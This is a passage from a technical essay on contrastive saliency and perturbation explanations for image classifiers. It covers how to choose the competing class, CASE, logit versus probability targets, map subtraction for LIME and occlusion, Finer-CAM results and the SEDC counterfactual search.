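Some philosophers deny that contrastive questions need special treatment. According to Gijsbers, Dennis Temple and John Carroll hold that explaining "P rather than Q" just means explaining P and, separately, explaining why Q didn't happen. For the shark, that would mean making one map for "hammerhead" and another for "tiger shark". If the maps use the same scale, they contain the comparison, but the user has to subtract one from the other by eye. Miller objects that this approach gives two complete explanations when the question is only about the difference.

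Lipton argued that explaining a contrast can be easier than explaining the fact itself. His preference for contemporary plays explained why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it didn't explain why he went out that evening. Christopher Hitchcock's version of the reduction can deal with this case. He treats "why P rather than Q?" as "why P, given that either P or Q happened?" For the shark, the question becomes why the label was "hammerhead", given that it was either "hammerhead" or "tiger shark". If *H* is the hammerhead and *T* the tiger shark, the probability of "hammerhead" under that assumption is

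$$\frac{P_H}{P_H + P_T} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_H - S_T)}}$$

This is 0.55 for the shark photograph, and it depends only on the difference between the two logits. So the answer involves the competing class even when the question is asked this way.

Gijsbers concludes that the dispute is mostly about words. He treats a contrastive explanation as one part of a full explanation, which would cover every alternative. Even on that view, the single-class map is not a full explanation, because a map of the hammerhead logit contains no information about the other classes' scores.

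In practice, single-class maps sometimes do reveal why a model went wrong. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) gives the example of a wooden toilet seat that a classifier labelled "paint brush". For each image, the method trains a small network to find a compact set of pixels that preserves the classifier's label when random noise replaces the rest. For the toilet seat, it kept almost only a decorative print on the seat.

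That looks like a good explanation of the error. It works because people already know that a decorative print is poor evidence for a toilet seat and can make the comparison themselves. The method also makes some comparison, because the remaining pixels must give "paint brush" a higher score than every other class, including "toilet seat", to preserve the label. A useful further test would be to cover the print and see whether the label changed to "toilet seat".

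Two other errors from the same paper are harder to interpret. The classifier labelled a photograph of a stinkhorn mushroom "goldfish", and the method kept the mushroom along with parts of the background. Suhail and colleagues concluded that the model had mostly ignored the mushroom, but its presence in the mask leaves some doubt. The classifier also labelled a charger "radio" with a probability of 0.28, which rose to 0.91 when the method kept the charger and removed the background. The background evidently wasn't needed for the mistake, but the mask doesn't show why the classifier favoured "radio" over "charger". Single-class maps seem most useful when they highlight something clearly unrelated to the true class.

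The last reply is that people using a classifier often don't know the true label. A researcher with a labelled test set knows that the photograph shows a tiger shark, but a diver using an identification app may not, and may not even realise that the app has made an error. This is a good reason not to rely on the true label as the competing class, but comparisons are still possible, since the user can ask why the app chose "hammerhead" over another plausible species.

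### Which class to compare with

A comparison with the wrong class can produce a correct but useless answer. Gijsbers retells how the bank robber Willie Sutton told a priest that he robbed banks "because that is where the money is". This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he didn't lead an honest life. A two-class classifier has only one competing class for each prediction, but an ImageNet classifier has 999.

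**The true label** is normally the best choice for someone investigating a known error, because it matches their question. It can mislead if the label is wrong or ambiguous, as Selvaraju and colleagues found for some of VGG-16's apparent mistakes. It may also be too narrow if the true class came far down the model's ranking. If "tiger shark" had ranked fortieth, removing the evidence that favoured "hammerhead" over it might have changed the prediction to "great white". Covering the highlighted parts and checking which class the model then predicts will reveal this problem.

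The **runner-up**, the class with the second-highest score, is always available and shows which alternative came closest to being predicted. Soltani, Kaufman and Pazzani suggest it in *User-Centric Enhancements to Explainable AI Algorithms for Image Classification* as one way of finding a competing class automatically. In the shark example, however, the runner-up is the great white. Comparing it with the hammerhead gives the head a score of only 0.1 and everything else zero, so the map is almost blank and the stripes don't appear.

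The runner-up can also be another object in the same scene. For the dessert photograph that a network labelled "ice cream" ahead of "chocolate sauce", comparing the two classes would probably only show where each food was. If a map divides neatly into two objects, the error may come from a picture with two reasonable labels rather than from confusion between similar classes.

The competing class can be **one that the model often confuses with the prediction**. Finding one requires a set of other photographs with known labels, but not the true label of the photograph being explained. This choice also avoids remote alternatives. Suppose a shark photograph adds nothing to the logit for "transverse flute". Subtracting zero from the hammerhead scores doesn't change them, so the contrastive map is identical to the single-class map. When the two maps look the same, the competing class may be too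 remote to be useful.

A competing class chosen from common confusions may have nothing to do with a particular error. Soltani and colleagues chose five pairs of birds that are easy to mix up, such as the common goldeneye and Barrow's goldeneye, but a network may confuse different pairs than people do.

**A group of classes.** Groups suit users who have no single alternative in mind. Elisha and colleagues include questions such as "Why Husky and not other Dogs?" in their classification of explanations, and they take their groups from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Soltani and colleagues point out that users can also ask at different levels, such as why a bird is a western grebe rather than a Clark's grebe, or why it is a grebe rather than a heron. The CWOX method groups classes that the model tends to confuse, and other methods weight all the competing classes at once.

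Averaging over a group of competing classes can hide important evidence. If the competing score in the shark example is the average of the tiger shark and great white logits, the stripes count against "hammerhead" by 0.4 instead of 0.8. With ten more unstriped species in the group, their effect would almost disappear. If removing one class from the group changes the map a great deal, showing the classes separately is better.

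The person asking may already have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) recommends using the decision-maker's own likely answer as the foil, so that the explanation addresses the gap in their reasoning. If the diver expected "tiger shark", then "tiger shark" is the foil, whether or not the diver is right.

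### CASE and the confusion matrix

Williamson and colleagues built their method, CASE, around the classes that a network often confuses. CASE extends Grad-CAM, so it uses gradients and doesn't perturb the image. It works in four steps:

1. Run the network on a set of labelled images and build a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network mistakes each class for each other class. Pick the classes most often confused with the one to be explained. The main experiments used three.
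2. Calculate the gradient of the explained class's logit at the last convolutional layer. Do the same for the three competing classes, and average their gradients.
3. Remove the part of the explained class's gradient that points in the same direction as this average.
4. Multiply what remains by the layer's activity, discard negative values and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

The third step is a projection. If γ<sub>u</sub> is the gradient for the explained class and γ̄ is the average for the competing classes, the remaining gradient is

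$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar{\gamma} \rangle}{\lVert \bar{\gamma} \rVert^2}\,\bar{\gamma}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. (The full formula also has a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

Suppose the layer has only two pattern detectors, one for fins and one for wide heads. The hammerhead gradient is (4, 3), so a small increase in the fin detector's activity raises the hammerhead logit by about four times that amount. The average gradient for the competing classes is (2, 0). The dot product of the two gradients is 8 and the squared length of the average is 4, so CASE subtracts 8 / 4 = 2 times the average, or (4, 0), from the hammerhead gradient. That leaves (0, 3), so only the wide head appears on the map.

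Unlike subtracting one class's score from another's, CASE can discard discriminating evidence along with shared evidence. In the example, fins raise the hammerhead logit twice as fast as they raise the competing logits, so they favour "hammerhead". Subtracting the scores would give a gradient of (2, 3), which keeps the fins, but CASE removes them completely. It would do the same if the competing gradient were (4, 0) or (1, 0), because only that gradient's direction matters.

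Williamson and colleagues compared CASE with Grad-CAM and four related methods on ImageNet photographs. They first checked whether the maps for the top two classes had a median overlap significantly below half. Then they removed the most important 5 percent of pixels and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. A larger fall suggests a more faithful map.

| Method | Networks with overlap below half | Fall, ConvNeXt | Fall, DenseNet | Fall, ResNet | Fall, VGG |
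|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 4 of 4 | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3 of 4 | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102 |
| ScoreCAM | 3 of 4 | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |
| LayerCAM | 2 of 4 | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
| AblationCAM | 1 of 4 | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |

CASE was the only method to pass the overlap test on all four networks. The comparison with Grad-CAM is the most informative because the two methods differ mainly in CASE's use of competing classes. Probability fell by about the same amount for both, so CASE separated the classes without doing worse on this measure of faithfulness.

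On VGG, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM produced significantly larger falls than CASE. The paper's text reports the same for Grad-CAM++, but its table shows a smaller fall than CASE's. Williamson and colleagues argue that a contrastive map may do worse on this test because removing evidence the classes share can reduce the predicted class's probability more than removing the evidence that distinguishes it.

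CASE pushes the two maps apart by design, so the overlap result is less impressive than it looks. Suppose the top two classes are each other's only competing class, and their gradients have a cosine of 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. After the projection, the cosine between the remaining gradients is always −0.9, so the maps would tend to separate whether or not the network relied on different evidence for the two classes. The effect should be weaker with three competing classes, although the researchers found that using one, three, five or ten made little difference to the overlap.

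The choice of layer mattered much more for some methods. On DenseNet, all six methods passed the overlap test at the final convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 pattern detectors were active for a typical class. When Williamson and colleagues switched to a later layer, where nearly all the detectors were active, only CASE and ScoreCAM passed. A Grad-CAM user could therefore get distinct or overlapping maps for the same classes and network, depending on the layer.

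Someone using CASE to explain why a tiger shark was labelled "hammerhead" needs the "hammerhead" column of the confusion matrix. In the usual layout, this column counts the other animals that the network calls hammerheads, while the row counts the labels it gives to real hammerheads. If they know the true class, they can skip the matrix and use that class alone, since the projection works with any competing class. Williamson and colleagues tested CASE only on photographs that the networks had classified correctly, so how well it would explain errors is unknown.

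## Which score to measure: one class or a difference between classes

Once the competing class is settled, anyone making a perturbation map has to decide which number to record each time they hide part of the image. Papers are often vague about this. Covert and colleagues list occlusion, LIME, RISE and SHAP as all explaining the model's prediction, which could mean a logit or a probability. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) says that current methods generally don't distinguish clearly between the two. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *Why Not Other Classes?* that classifiers built with PyTorch usually output logits, so tools often explain a logit even when a method's inventors intended it for probabilities.

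### Four targets and one photograph

There are four obvious choices for the score to measure. Here *c* is the predicted class, *r* is the competing class, and *S* and *P* are a class's logit and softmax probability, as before.

| Target | Formula | Classes involved |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted-class logit | $S_c$ | One |
| Predicted-class probability | $P_c$ | All |
| Logit difference | $S_c - S_r$ | Two |
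| Log-odds against all other classes | $\log \dfrac{P_c}{1-P_c}$ | All |

The weight of evidence that Zintgraf and colleagues used is a change in the last of these, with logarithms to base 2. Natural logarithms are more convenient here, because they give

$$\log \frac{P_c}{1-P_c} = S_c - \log \sum_{s \neq c} e^{S_s}$$

The log-odds therefore compare the predicted class's logit with a combined score for all the other classes.

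Suppose a classifier with three classes labels a photograph of a husky in the snow "wolf". The logits below are made up:

| Image | Wolf logit | Husky logit | Cat logit | Probability of wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.721 |
| Head hidden | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.629 |
| Snow hidden | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.366 |

Occlusion scores each part by how far the target falls when that part is hidden:

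| Target | Head | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf logit | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability of wolf | 0.093 | 0.355 |
| Wolf logit minus husky logit | 0 | 1.5 |
| Log-odds of wolf | 0.43 | 1.5 |

The rows use different units, so scores can only be compared within a row. The map of the wolf logit ranks the head first. The other three rank the snow first, and hiding the snow does correct the label. The head is shared evidence because it adds 2.5 to both the wolf and husky logits, and only the logit difference gives it a score of exactly zero.

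The head still gets a small score when the probability or the log-odds is measured, because it is evidence that the animal is a wolf or a husky rather than a cat. Hiding the head lowers the wolf and husky logits but not the cat logit, so the probability of "cat" rises from 0.013 to 0.140, and part of that increase comes from "wolf".

### How a probability involves the other classes

In this example, an ordinary single-class map of the probability gives the right ranking without anyone naming the husky. The reason lies in the softmax formula. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how a probability responds to small changes in the logits. Raising the class's own logit increases its probability at a rate of $P_c(1-P_c)$, and raising the logit of another class *s* decreases it at a rate of $P_cP_s$. Adding up the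 effects of all the logits gives

$$\nabla P_c = P_c(1-P_c)\left(\nabla S_c - \sum_{s \neq c} \frac{P_s}{1-P_c}\,\nabla S_s\right)$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, and the fractions in the sum are weights that add up to 1. Each weight is one competing class's share of the total probability of all the competing classes. In the husky photograph, the weights are 0.953 for the husky and 0.047 for the cat. A gradient map of the wolf probability is therefore very close to 0.20 times a gradient map of the wolf–husky logit difference.

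Wang and Wang call the expression in the large brackets the weighted contrast, and show that several gradient-based methods produce it when applied to the probability instead of the logit. Cai proves an equivalent result for Grad-CAM before it discards negative values. The map for the probability is a sum of the differences between the predicted class's logit map and each other class's logit map, with more weight on the other classes that are more probable.

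The criticism that single-class maps contain no information about competing classes is strictly true only of logit maps. Wang and Wang observe that most perturbation methods explain the probability, and probability maps already take other classes into account.

However, the formula applies only to tiny changes, and hiding a husky's head is a large one. The formula would predict a fall of about 0.024 in the wolf probability, but the actual fall is 0.093. As the wolf and husky logits drop, the cat's share of the probability grows, which changes the weights. A perturbation map of the probability still compares the class with the others, but no single set of weights describes that comparison.

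With only two classes, the comparison is exact. The probabilities add up to 1, so

$$P_1 - P_2 = P_1 - (1 - P_1) = 2P_1 - 1$$

Occlusion and Shapley values measure changes, so the −1 cancels out and every score for the difference is exactly twice the score for the single class. The same is true of LIME if its penalty doesn't apply to the regression's constant term, which absorbs the −1. RISE averages scores instead of subtracting them, so its map is doubled and then lowered by about 1 everywhere. The pattern stays the same apart from sampling noise. One map was therefore enough for Ribeiro and colleagues' two-class wolf detector.

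This doesn't hold for logits. In a two-class model with a separate logit for each class, both logits can rise at once, and a map of one of them would show that rise as importance. Many two-class models have a single output instead, and Wang and Wang show that this output plays the role of the difference between the two logits.

### Very confident predictions

When the model is nearly certain, the factor $P_c(1-P_c)$ makes a region's score small even if the region strongly affects the logit. Suppose the logits are 12 for wolf, 3 for husky and 0 for cat, and hiding one region lowers the wolf logit by 5. The probability of "wolf" falls only from 0.9999 to 0.981, so the region scores 0.019, although the log-odds of "wolf" fall by 5.

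In a gradient map of the probability, the factor is the same for every pixel, so it dims the whole map without changing its pattern, unless the numbers become too small for the computer to store accurately. The gradient of the log-odds is the expression in brackets without the factor. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses this property to trace a language model's outputs to its training data. As the model's confidence in a word approaches certainty, the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the logits shrinks to zero, while that of the log-odds stays above a fixed minimum.

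Switching from probability to log-odds never changes how occlusion ranks the parts of an image, only the gaps between their scores, because log-odds rise whenever probability does. The ranking can change with LIME, RISE and Shapley values, because these methods combine results from many altered images, and a drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.98 is a much larger drop in log-odds than one from 0.51 to 0.50.

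### When the probability is misleading too

The husky example flatters the probability because the husky is the only serious competitor. Now suppose that a classifier makes an error on a photograph for which three classes are close together. Two regions of the photograph, R and S, affect the logits as follows:

| Image | Predicted class | True class | Third class | Probability of predicted class |
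|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.391 |
| R hidden | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.195 |
| S hidden | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.280 |

Hiding R lowers the predicted class's probability by 0.196, and hiding S lowers it by 0.111, so a map of these drops makes R look more important. The log-odds give the same ranking, with scores of 0.98 for R and 0.50 for S, as does the predicted-class logit, with 1.5 and 0.5. But R adds the same amount to the logits of the predicted and true classes, so the difference between them stays at 0.2 when R is hidden. It drops to −0.3 when S is hidden.

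Covering S produces the true class. Someone who trusted the probability map and covered R instead would see the label change to the third class, which is also wrong, but might take the change as confirmation of the explanation.

R matters to the prediction because it kept the third class from winning. The probability map fails here because it compares the predicted class with all the others, each weighted in proportion to its probability. For small changes, the true class has a weight of 0.525 and the third class 0.475, so nearly half of the comparison is with a class the user didn't ask about. Probability maps are a good substitute for a comparison with the true class only when the true class holds most of the remaining probability.

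### What a single logit leaves open

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because the extra factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. This holds even if the amount depends on the image, for example if it is large whenever the top left corner contains something bright. Every logit map would then highlight that corner, even though the corner had no influence on any prediction.

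Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, an image network trained on ImageNet. They added up the activity at the top left position of its last pooling layer, then added ten times that total to every logit. The altered network gave exactly the same probabilities as the original. The Grad-CAM maps computed from logits for a football, a maze and a dog all moved to the top left corner, while the maps computed from probabilities didn't change.

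They used gradients but say that the argument extends easily to methods based on larger differences. With occlusion, hiding the corner would lower every logit by the same amount, so the corner would get a high score in every single-class logit map. In a map of the logit difference, that amount cancels out.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) goes further and concludes that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own, which seems too strong for ordinary networks. The paper itself starts from the observation that logit gradients usually look structured and informative, even though the training loss doesn't require it. Lerma and Lucas altered their network deliberately. They suggest that training could produce the same effect by accident, but they don't show that it does. Still, evidence that raises every logit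 equally is an extreme case of shared evidence, and a logit map can't distinguish it from evidence that decided the label.

Lerma and Lucas generally prefer the probability, partly because the gradient of one class's probability captures everything an input contributes to the training loss. But their argument here assumes that the model's prediction is correct. When the model is wrong, the loss depends on the probability of the true class, so the same reasoning would be grounds for mapping that class instead of the predicted one.

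They make an exception for Grad-CAM, which they suggest may do better with logits because its probability gradients tend to vanish. The 2024 benchmark instead found that Grad-CAM and its relatives tended to do better with probabilities. Methods that add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one did better with logits, and simple gradient methods varied. Logits were better at locating the relevant region for both of these groups. Wang and Wang likewise concluded that logit maps are better at locating objects and probability maps at showing the contrast between classes. When explaining an error, the contrast matters more because the user usually knows where the animal is.

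### Subtracting one map from another

Users can already make a LIME map for each class and compare them. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) objects that the same superpixels may matter to two classes to different degrees, and that comparing separate maps can lead to conclusions with no theoretical basis. It proposes fitting a single decision tree to several classes at once. For many perturbation methods, however, it is simpler and still sound to subtract the competing class's map from the predicted class's map, because the result is exactly the map of the difference between their scores.

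This works whenever an importance score is a weighted sum of the model's outputs and the weights don't depend on the class. If $u_j$ is the output for the *j*th altered image and $w_{ij}$ is the weight it has in the score of part *i*, then

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\left(u_j^{(c)} - u_j^{(r)}\right) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,u_j^{(c)} - \sum_j w_{ij}\,u_j^{(r)}$$

The left side is the score for the difference, and the right side is one class's score minus the other's. It remains to check the weights for each method:

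- **Occlusion** gives the intact image a weight of 1 and the image without part *i* a weight of −1.
- **RISE** weights each output by how visible its mask leaves the pixel, divided by *qN*. As Petsiuk and colleagues put it, the map is a linear combination of the masks.
- **Shapley values** use fixed fractions, positive for images in which the part is visible and negative for those in which it is hidden.
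- **LIME** is less obvious, because it fits a regression. But the regression has an explicit solution:

$$b = (Z^\top W Z + \Lambda)^{-1} Z^\top W\, y$$

Each row of *Z* is one mask, with an extra 1 for the constant term. *W* holds the sample weights, Λ is the penalty on large coefficients, and *y* holds the model's outputs. If every class uses the same samples, weights and penalty, only *y* changes between classes. The coefficients for $y_c - y_r$ are therefore the coefficients for $y_c$ minus those for $y_r$.

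Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) proved in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that, as the number of samples grows, LIME's explanation of a sum of models approaches the sum of its explanations of the individual models. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) had already shown this for tabular data and checked it by adding two models. Garreau and Mardaoui mention sampling noise and a small error from the penalty, which their theorem leaves out. Neither matters when both classes use the same altered images and the same penalty, because the formula above then holds for any number of samples.

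In the husky photograph, the occlusion scores for the husky logit are 2.5 for the head and 0 for the snow. Subtracting them from the wolf scores of 2.5 and 1.5 leaves 0 for the head and 1.5 for the snow, as in the earlier table.

The subtraction has to start from the right scores. Subtracting the two probability maps gives a correct map of the probability difference, but the head then scores 0.059 instead of zero, because the cat still affects both probabilities. Subtracting the two log-odds maps gives the head 0.24. Shared evidence cancels completely only with logits or with the logarithms of the probabilities. The second option is useful when a system reveals only its probabilities, since the softmax total cancels out:

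$$\log P_c - \log P_r = S_c - S_r$$

### What breaks the subtraction

Many programs process each map before showing it, and subtracting the finished maps can then give the wrong answer.

LIME often keeps only a few superpixels in each explanation. Suppose it keeps just one for the husky photograph, the effects of head and snow add up, and the samples are balanced. The wolf and husky explanations both keep the head, each with a score of 2.5, so subtracting one from the other leaves a blank map. If LIME selects its one superpixel after the subtraction, it picks the snow. A penalty that sets small coefficients to zero causes the same problem, because it selects different superpixels for different classes. Garreau and Mardaoui left such selection steps out of their analysis.

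Grad-CAM and related methods usually clip negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU. If a region lowers the wolf logit by 1 and the husky logit by 3, it favours "wolf" over "husky" by 2, but both clipped maps show zero there, and so does their difference. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, give this as the reason that subtracting finished maps isn't equivalent to their method, which compares the classes before clipping. In their examples, direct subtraction produced noisy maps.

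The difference between the two maps also stops matching the map of the logit difference if each map is first rescaled to the same maximum brightness. If the head added 2.5 to the wolf logit and 1.0 to the husky logit, and was the brightest part of both maps, subtracting the rescaled maps would give it zero instead of 1.5. Both maps need to be rescaled by the same factor, or left unscaled until after the subtraction.

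Subtracting optimised masks, such as Fong and Vedaldi's, isn't meaningful because they show which region to remove rather than how much it adds to the score. If the wolf mask and the husky mask cover the same area, their difference is zero everywhere, even if the area adds 3 to one logit and 2 to the other. The search for a mask therefore has to use the logit difference from the start.

Using separate random samples for the two maps is a milder problem. The subtraction is still right on average, but the result contains the noise from both maps. This matters most when the two classes are similar, because the difference between their maps is then small compared with the noise.

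### Contrastive occlusion and LIME in practice

These results lead to a simple procedure for an error:

1. Choose the competing class, normally the true one.
2. Make one set of altered images and run the classifier once on each, saving the scores for all classes.
3. For each altered image, subtract the competing class's logit from the predicted class's logit. If only probabilities are available, subtract their logarithms.
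4. For occlusion, subtract each of these differences from the difference for the intact image. For LIME, fit one regression to the differences, and choose which superpixels to show only at this stage.
5. Use one colour for positive scores, which favour the predicted class, and another for negative scores, which favour the competing class.
6. Hide the parts with the highest positive scores together and check which class the model now predicts.

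The two single-class maps are worth keeping as well, on the same scale, because a score of zero in the contrastive map can mean either that a part strongly supported both classes or that it affected neither. The user can't tell these apart from the difference alone, and may want to know whether the animal affected either class's score.

The last step shows whether a third class would win, which a logit difference between two classes can't show. The result also depends on what fills the hidden regions. Sokol and Flach used a photograph that Google's Inception network labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 0.83. When they hid all but one superpixel behind average colours, "Eskimo dog" still had a probability of 0.77. When they used black instead, "Siberian husky" led with 0.59, followed by "chihuahua" with 0.17. If a competing class wins with only one filling, the filling may be the reason.

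### Early contrastive maps

Most experiments on the choice of target have used methods that pass information backwards through the network, rather than occlusion or LIME. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) started from a picture of a zebra and an elephant. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method, gave the same map for both animals. A contrastive version highlighted only the zebra when explaining "zebra".

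Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, adapted Grad-CAM to questions of the form "why P rather than Q?" They replaced the gradient of P's logit with the gradient of the loss the network would incur if Q were the right answer. When the network is confident in P, this is almost the same as using the gradient of P's logit minus Q's. Ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the bird's body for "spoonbill", while the contrastive map for "spoonbill rather than flamingo" highlighted its neck. Comparing a bull mastiff with a boxer highlighted the snout, but most of the other 998 comparisons, such as with a golf ball or a minibus, just highlighted the dog's face. Prabhushankar and colleagues presented these maps as illustrations and didn't measure whether the contrastive maps were more faithful than the ordinary ones.

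### Testing four gradient targets

Wang and Wang did run measurements. They compared four targets:

| Name | Target |
|---|---|
| Original | The class's logit |
| Mean | Its logit minus the average of all the others |
| Max | Its logit minus the highest of the others |
| Weighted | Its logit minus a weighted average of the others, using the weights from the probability formula |

For the predicted class, "max" is the logit difference with the runner-up, and "weighted" gives the same pattern as the probability. Wang and Wang's first experiment used nine networks and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. For each target, they used the gradient to change every pixel very slightly in the class's favor. If the gradient captures what decides the label, accuracy should improve. They found that the weighted target increased the class's probability and the accuracy the most, and that changes in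 the logit didn't match changes in the probability or the accuracy.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the work with their own code in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* They had to correct an equation, and they learned from Wang and Wang that the largest pixel change had been 0.003, not 0.001 as published. With those corrections, they again found that the weighted and max targets raised probability and accuracy, while the original and mean targets raised the logit. Higher logits alone don't fix errors, because the other classes' logits can rise too.

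The second experiment is closer to perturbation. Wang and Wang trained a version of VGG-16 to recognise 200 species of bird and made Grad-CAM maps for its top two species, using either the logit or the weighted target. They kept the negative values that Grad-CAM normally discards. Then they blurred part of the image, keeping either the regions with positive values for a species or those with negative values. They measured the relative probability, which is one species' share of the top two species' combined probability. They included only images in which the second species had a probability above 0.1.

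These are the results from the reproduction:

| Regions kept | Map | Top species (0.712 before blurring) | Second species (0.288 before blurring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 0.747 | 0.461 |
| Positive | Weighted | 0.858 | 0.759 |
| Negative | Original | 0.428 | 0.402 |
| Negative | Weighted | 0.271 | 0.199 |

Keeping the regions that supposedly supported the second species raised its share to 0.461 with the original map, still below the first species' share, and to 0.759 with the weighted map. Keeping only the regions that the original map marked as evidence against the second species should have lowered its share, but raised it from 0.288 to 0.402. A likely reason is that blurring much of a bird makes the network less confident about its species, and the original map didn't separate the two species well enough to offset this.

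In Wang and Wang's own results, the score for the second species similarly rose from 0.290 to 0.406 with the original map and to 0.776 with the weighted one. Weighted maps also did better on aircraft, food, flowers and cars, but by varying amounts. On food, the original map raised the second class from 0.286 to 0.669 and the weighted map raised it to 0.888, so a logit map isn't always a poor guide to the contrast.

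Eriksson and colleagues object that the weighted map's advantage is very much expected, because the test scores each map by its effect on probability, and the weighted map explains the probability. This limits what we can conclude from the result about faithfulness in general. The objection matters less for someone investigating an error, who wants to know what moves the model from one class to the other. The result still shows that the logit map is often a bad way to find that out.

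The advantage also depended on having a close competitor. On images where the second species had a probability below 0.1, the top species' probability started at 0.985. Keeping the positive regions left it almost unchanged, at 0.981 with the original map and 0.979 with the weighted one. Keeping the negative regions lowered it to 0.442 with the original map and 0.351 with the weighted one, so the weighted map retained some advantage there. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that when the remaining probability is spread over many unlikely classes, their contributions tend to cancel out. They add that a comparison with the correct class could still be useful when the classifier is confidently wrong. That would require a logit difference with the true class, because the weighted target gives an improbable class little weight unless it holds most of the remaining probability.

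Neither set of averages is specifically about errors. Wang and Wang's opening example may not be the error it appears to be, because Eriksson and colleagues report that the figure gives the wrong label for the bird. The figure labels it a black-footed albatross, to which the network gave a probability of 0.221, against 0.731 for northern fulmar. Blurring the parts that Grad-CAM marked as evidence against "albatross" lowered the albatross probability to 0.013, while blurring the parts that the weighted map marked raised it to 0.835.

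### Changing only the target

Finer-CAM gives a cleaner idea of how much the target matters, because Zhang and colleagues added it to three existing methods and left the rest of each method alone. Its target is

$$S_c - \gamma S_r$$

where γ sets the strength of the comparison. A value of 0 gives the ordinary single-class map and 1 gives the logit difference. The default is 0.6, with the results averaged over the three most similar classes. At this setting, some shared evidence remains. The head in the husky photograph would score 2.5 − 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.0, compared with 1.5 for the snow.

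One of the three methods, Score-CAM, works by perturbation. It multiplies the image by the activity of each of the network's pattern detectors, runs the classifier on the result and uses the class's score to weight that detector. To measure the effect of the new target, Zhang and colleagues removed the 5 percent of pixels ranked highest in each map. They then subtracted the fall in the most similar class's probability from the fall in the explained class's probability. A larger difference means that the removed pixels were more specific to the explained class.

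| Method | 525 bird species | 200 bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.174 | 0.101 | 0.055 |
| Grad-CAM with Finer-CAM | 0.192 | 0.112 | 0.060 |
| Score-CAM | 0.151 | 0.090 | 0.051 |
| Score-CAM with Finer-CAM | 0.163 | 0.098 | 0.054 |

The new target improved every result, but only by about 6 to 11 percent. It made almost no difference on a standard test that tracks only the explained class's probability as pixels disappear. These gains are much smaller than in the bird-blurring experiment, which used only images with a close second class and altered larger areas.

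The gain depended on which class the top class was compared with. With Grad-CAM on the larger bird collection, the score was 0.174 with no comparison, 0.198 when the top class was compared with the runner-up, 0.178 with the third-ranked class and 0.174 with the fourth. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing with the runner-up directly optimises their measure, so this test has the same weakness that Eriksson and colleagues found in the earlier one. The Score-CAM results are still the most relevant to perturbation methods, because they show a small but consistent benefit from changing the target while the perturbations stay the same.

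## Removing parts of an image until the predicted class changes

A contrastive map ranks the parts of an image, but the user still has to decide how many of the top-ranked parts matter. Some methods avoid that decision by hiding different combinations of regions, running the classifier on each altered image, and returning a small set of regions whose removal changes the predicted class.

### The SEDC search

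SEDC, short for Search for EviDence Counterfactual, originally found the words that a document classifier relied on. Vermeire, Brughmans and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable image classification with evidence counterfactual*, adapted it to images. Let *D* be all the parts of an image, as before, and let *C*(*S*) be the class that the model predicts when only the parts in *S* are visible. If the original prediction is *c*, SEDC looks for a set *E* such that

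$$C(D \setminus E) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad C(D \setminus E') = c \ \text{ for every } E' \subsetneq E$$

The first condition means that hiding *E* changes the label. The second, irreducibility, means that hiding only some of *E* doesn't. The search works as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which Vermeire and colleagues call segments. They used an algorithm called quickshift.
2. Blur each segment on its own and run the classifier. If this changes the label for any segment, go to step 5.
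3. Otherwise, take the combination that has lowered the predicted class's score the most so far, and try adding each of the other segments to it.
4. If none of these larger sets changes the label, add them to the list of candidates, delete the one just expanded and repeat step 3.
5. If several sets changed the label in the same round, return the one that lowered the predicted class's score the most.

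This is a best-first search. It usually builds on the latest combination of removed parts, but it can go back to a smaller combination that now looks more promising. It also needs a time limit, because the predicted class may never change.

In a photograph of a chihuahua with 37 segments, blurring two segments near the nose changed the label to "French bulldog". A best-first search can find such a pair in 73 runs of the classifier: 37 to test each segment alone and 36 to test the best segment paired with each of the others. Testing every pair would take 666 runs.

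### Requiring a particular class to win

SEDC accepts any new label, which is a problem when the original label was wrong. In the earlier example with three close classes, hiding region R made the third class win, and hiding region S made the true class win. Either region meets SEDC's conditions, but SEDC would return R because hiding it lowers the predicted class's probability more, so the user would learn how to get another wrong label rather than the true one.

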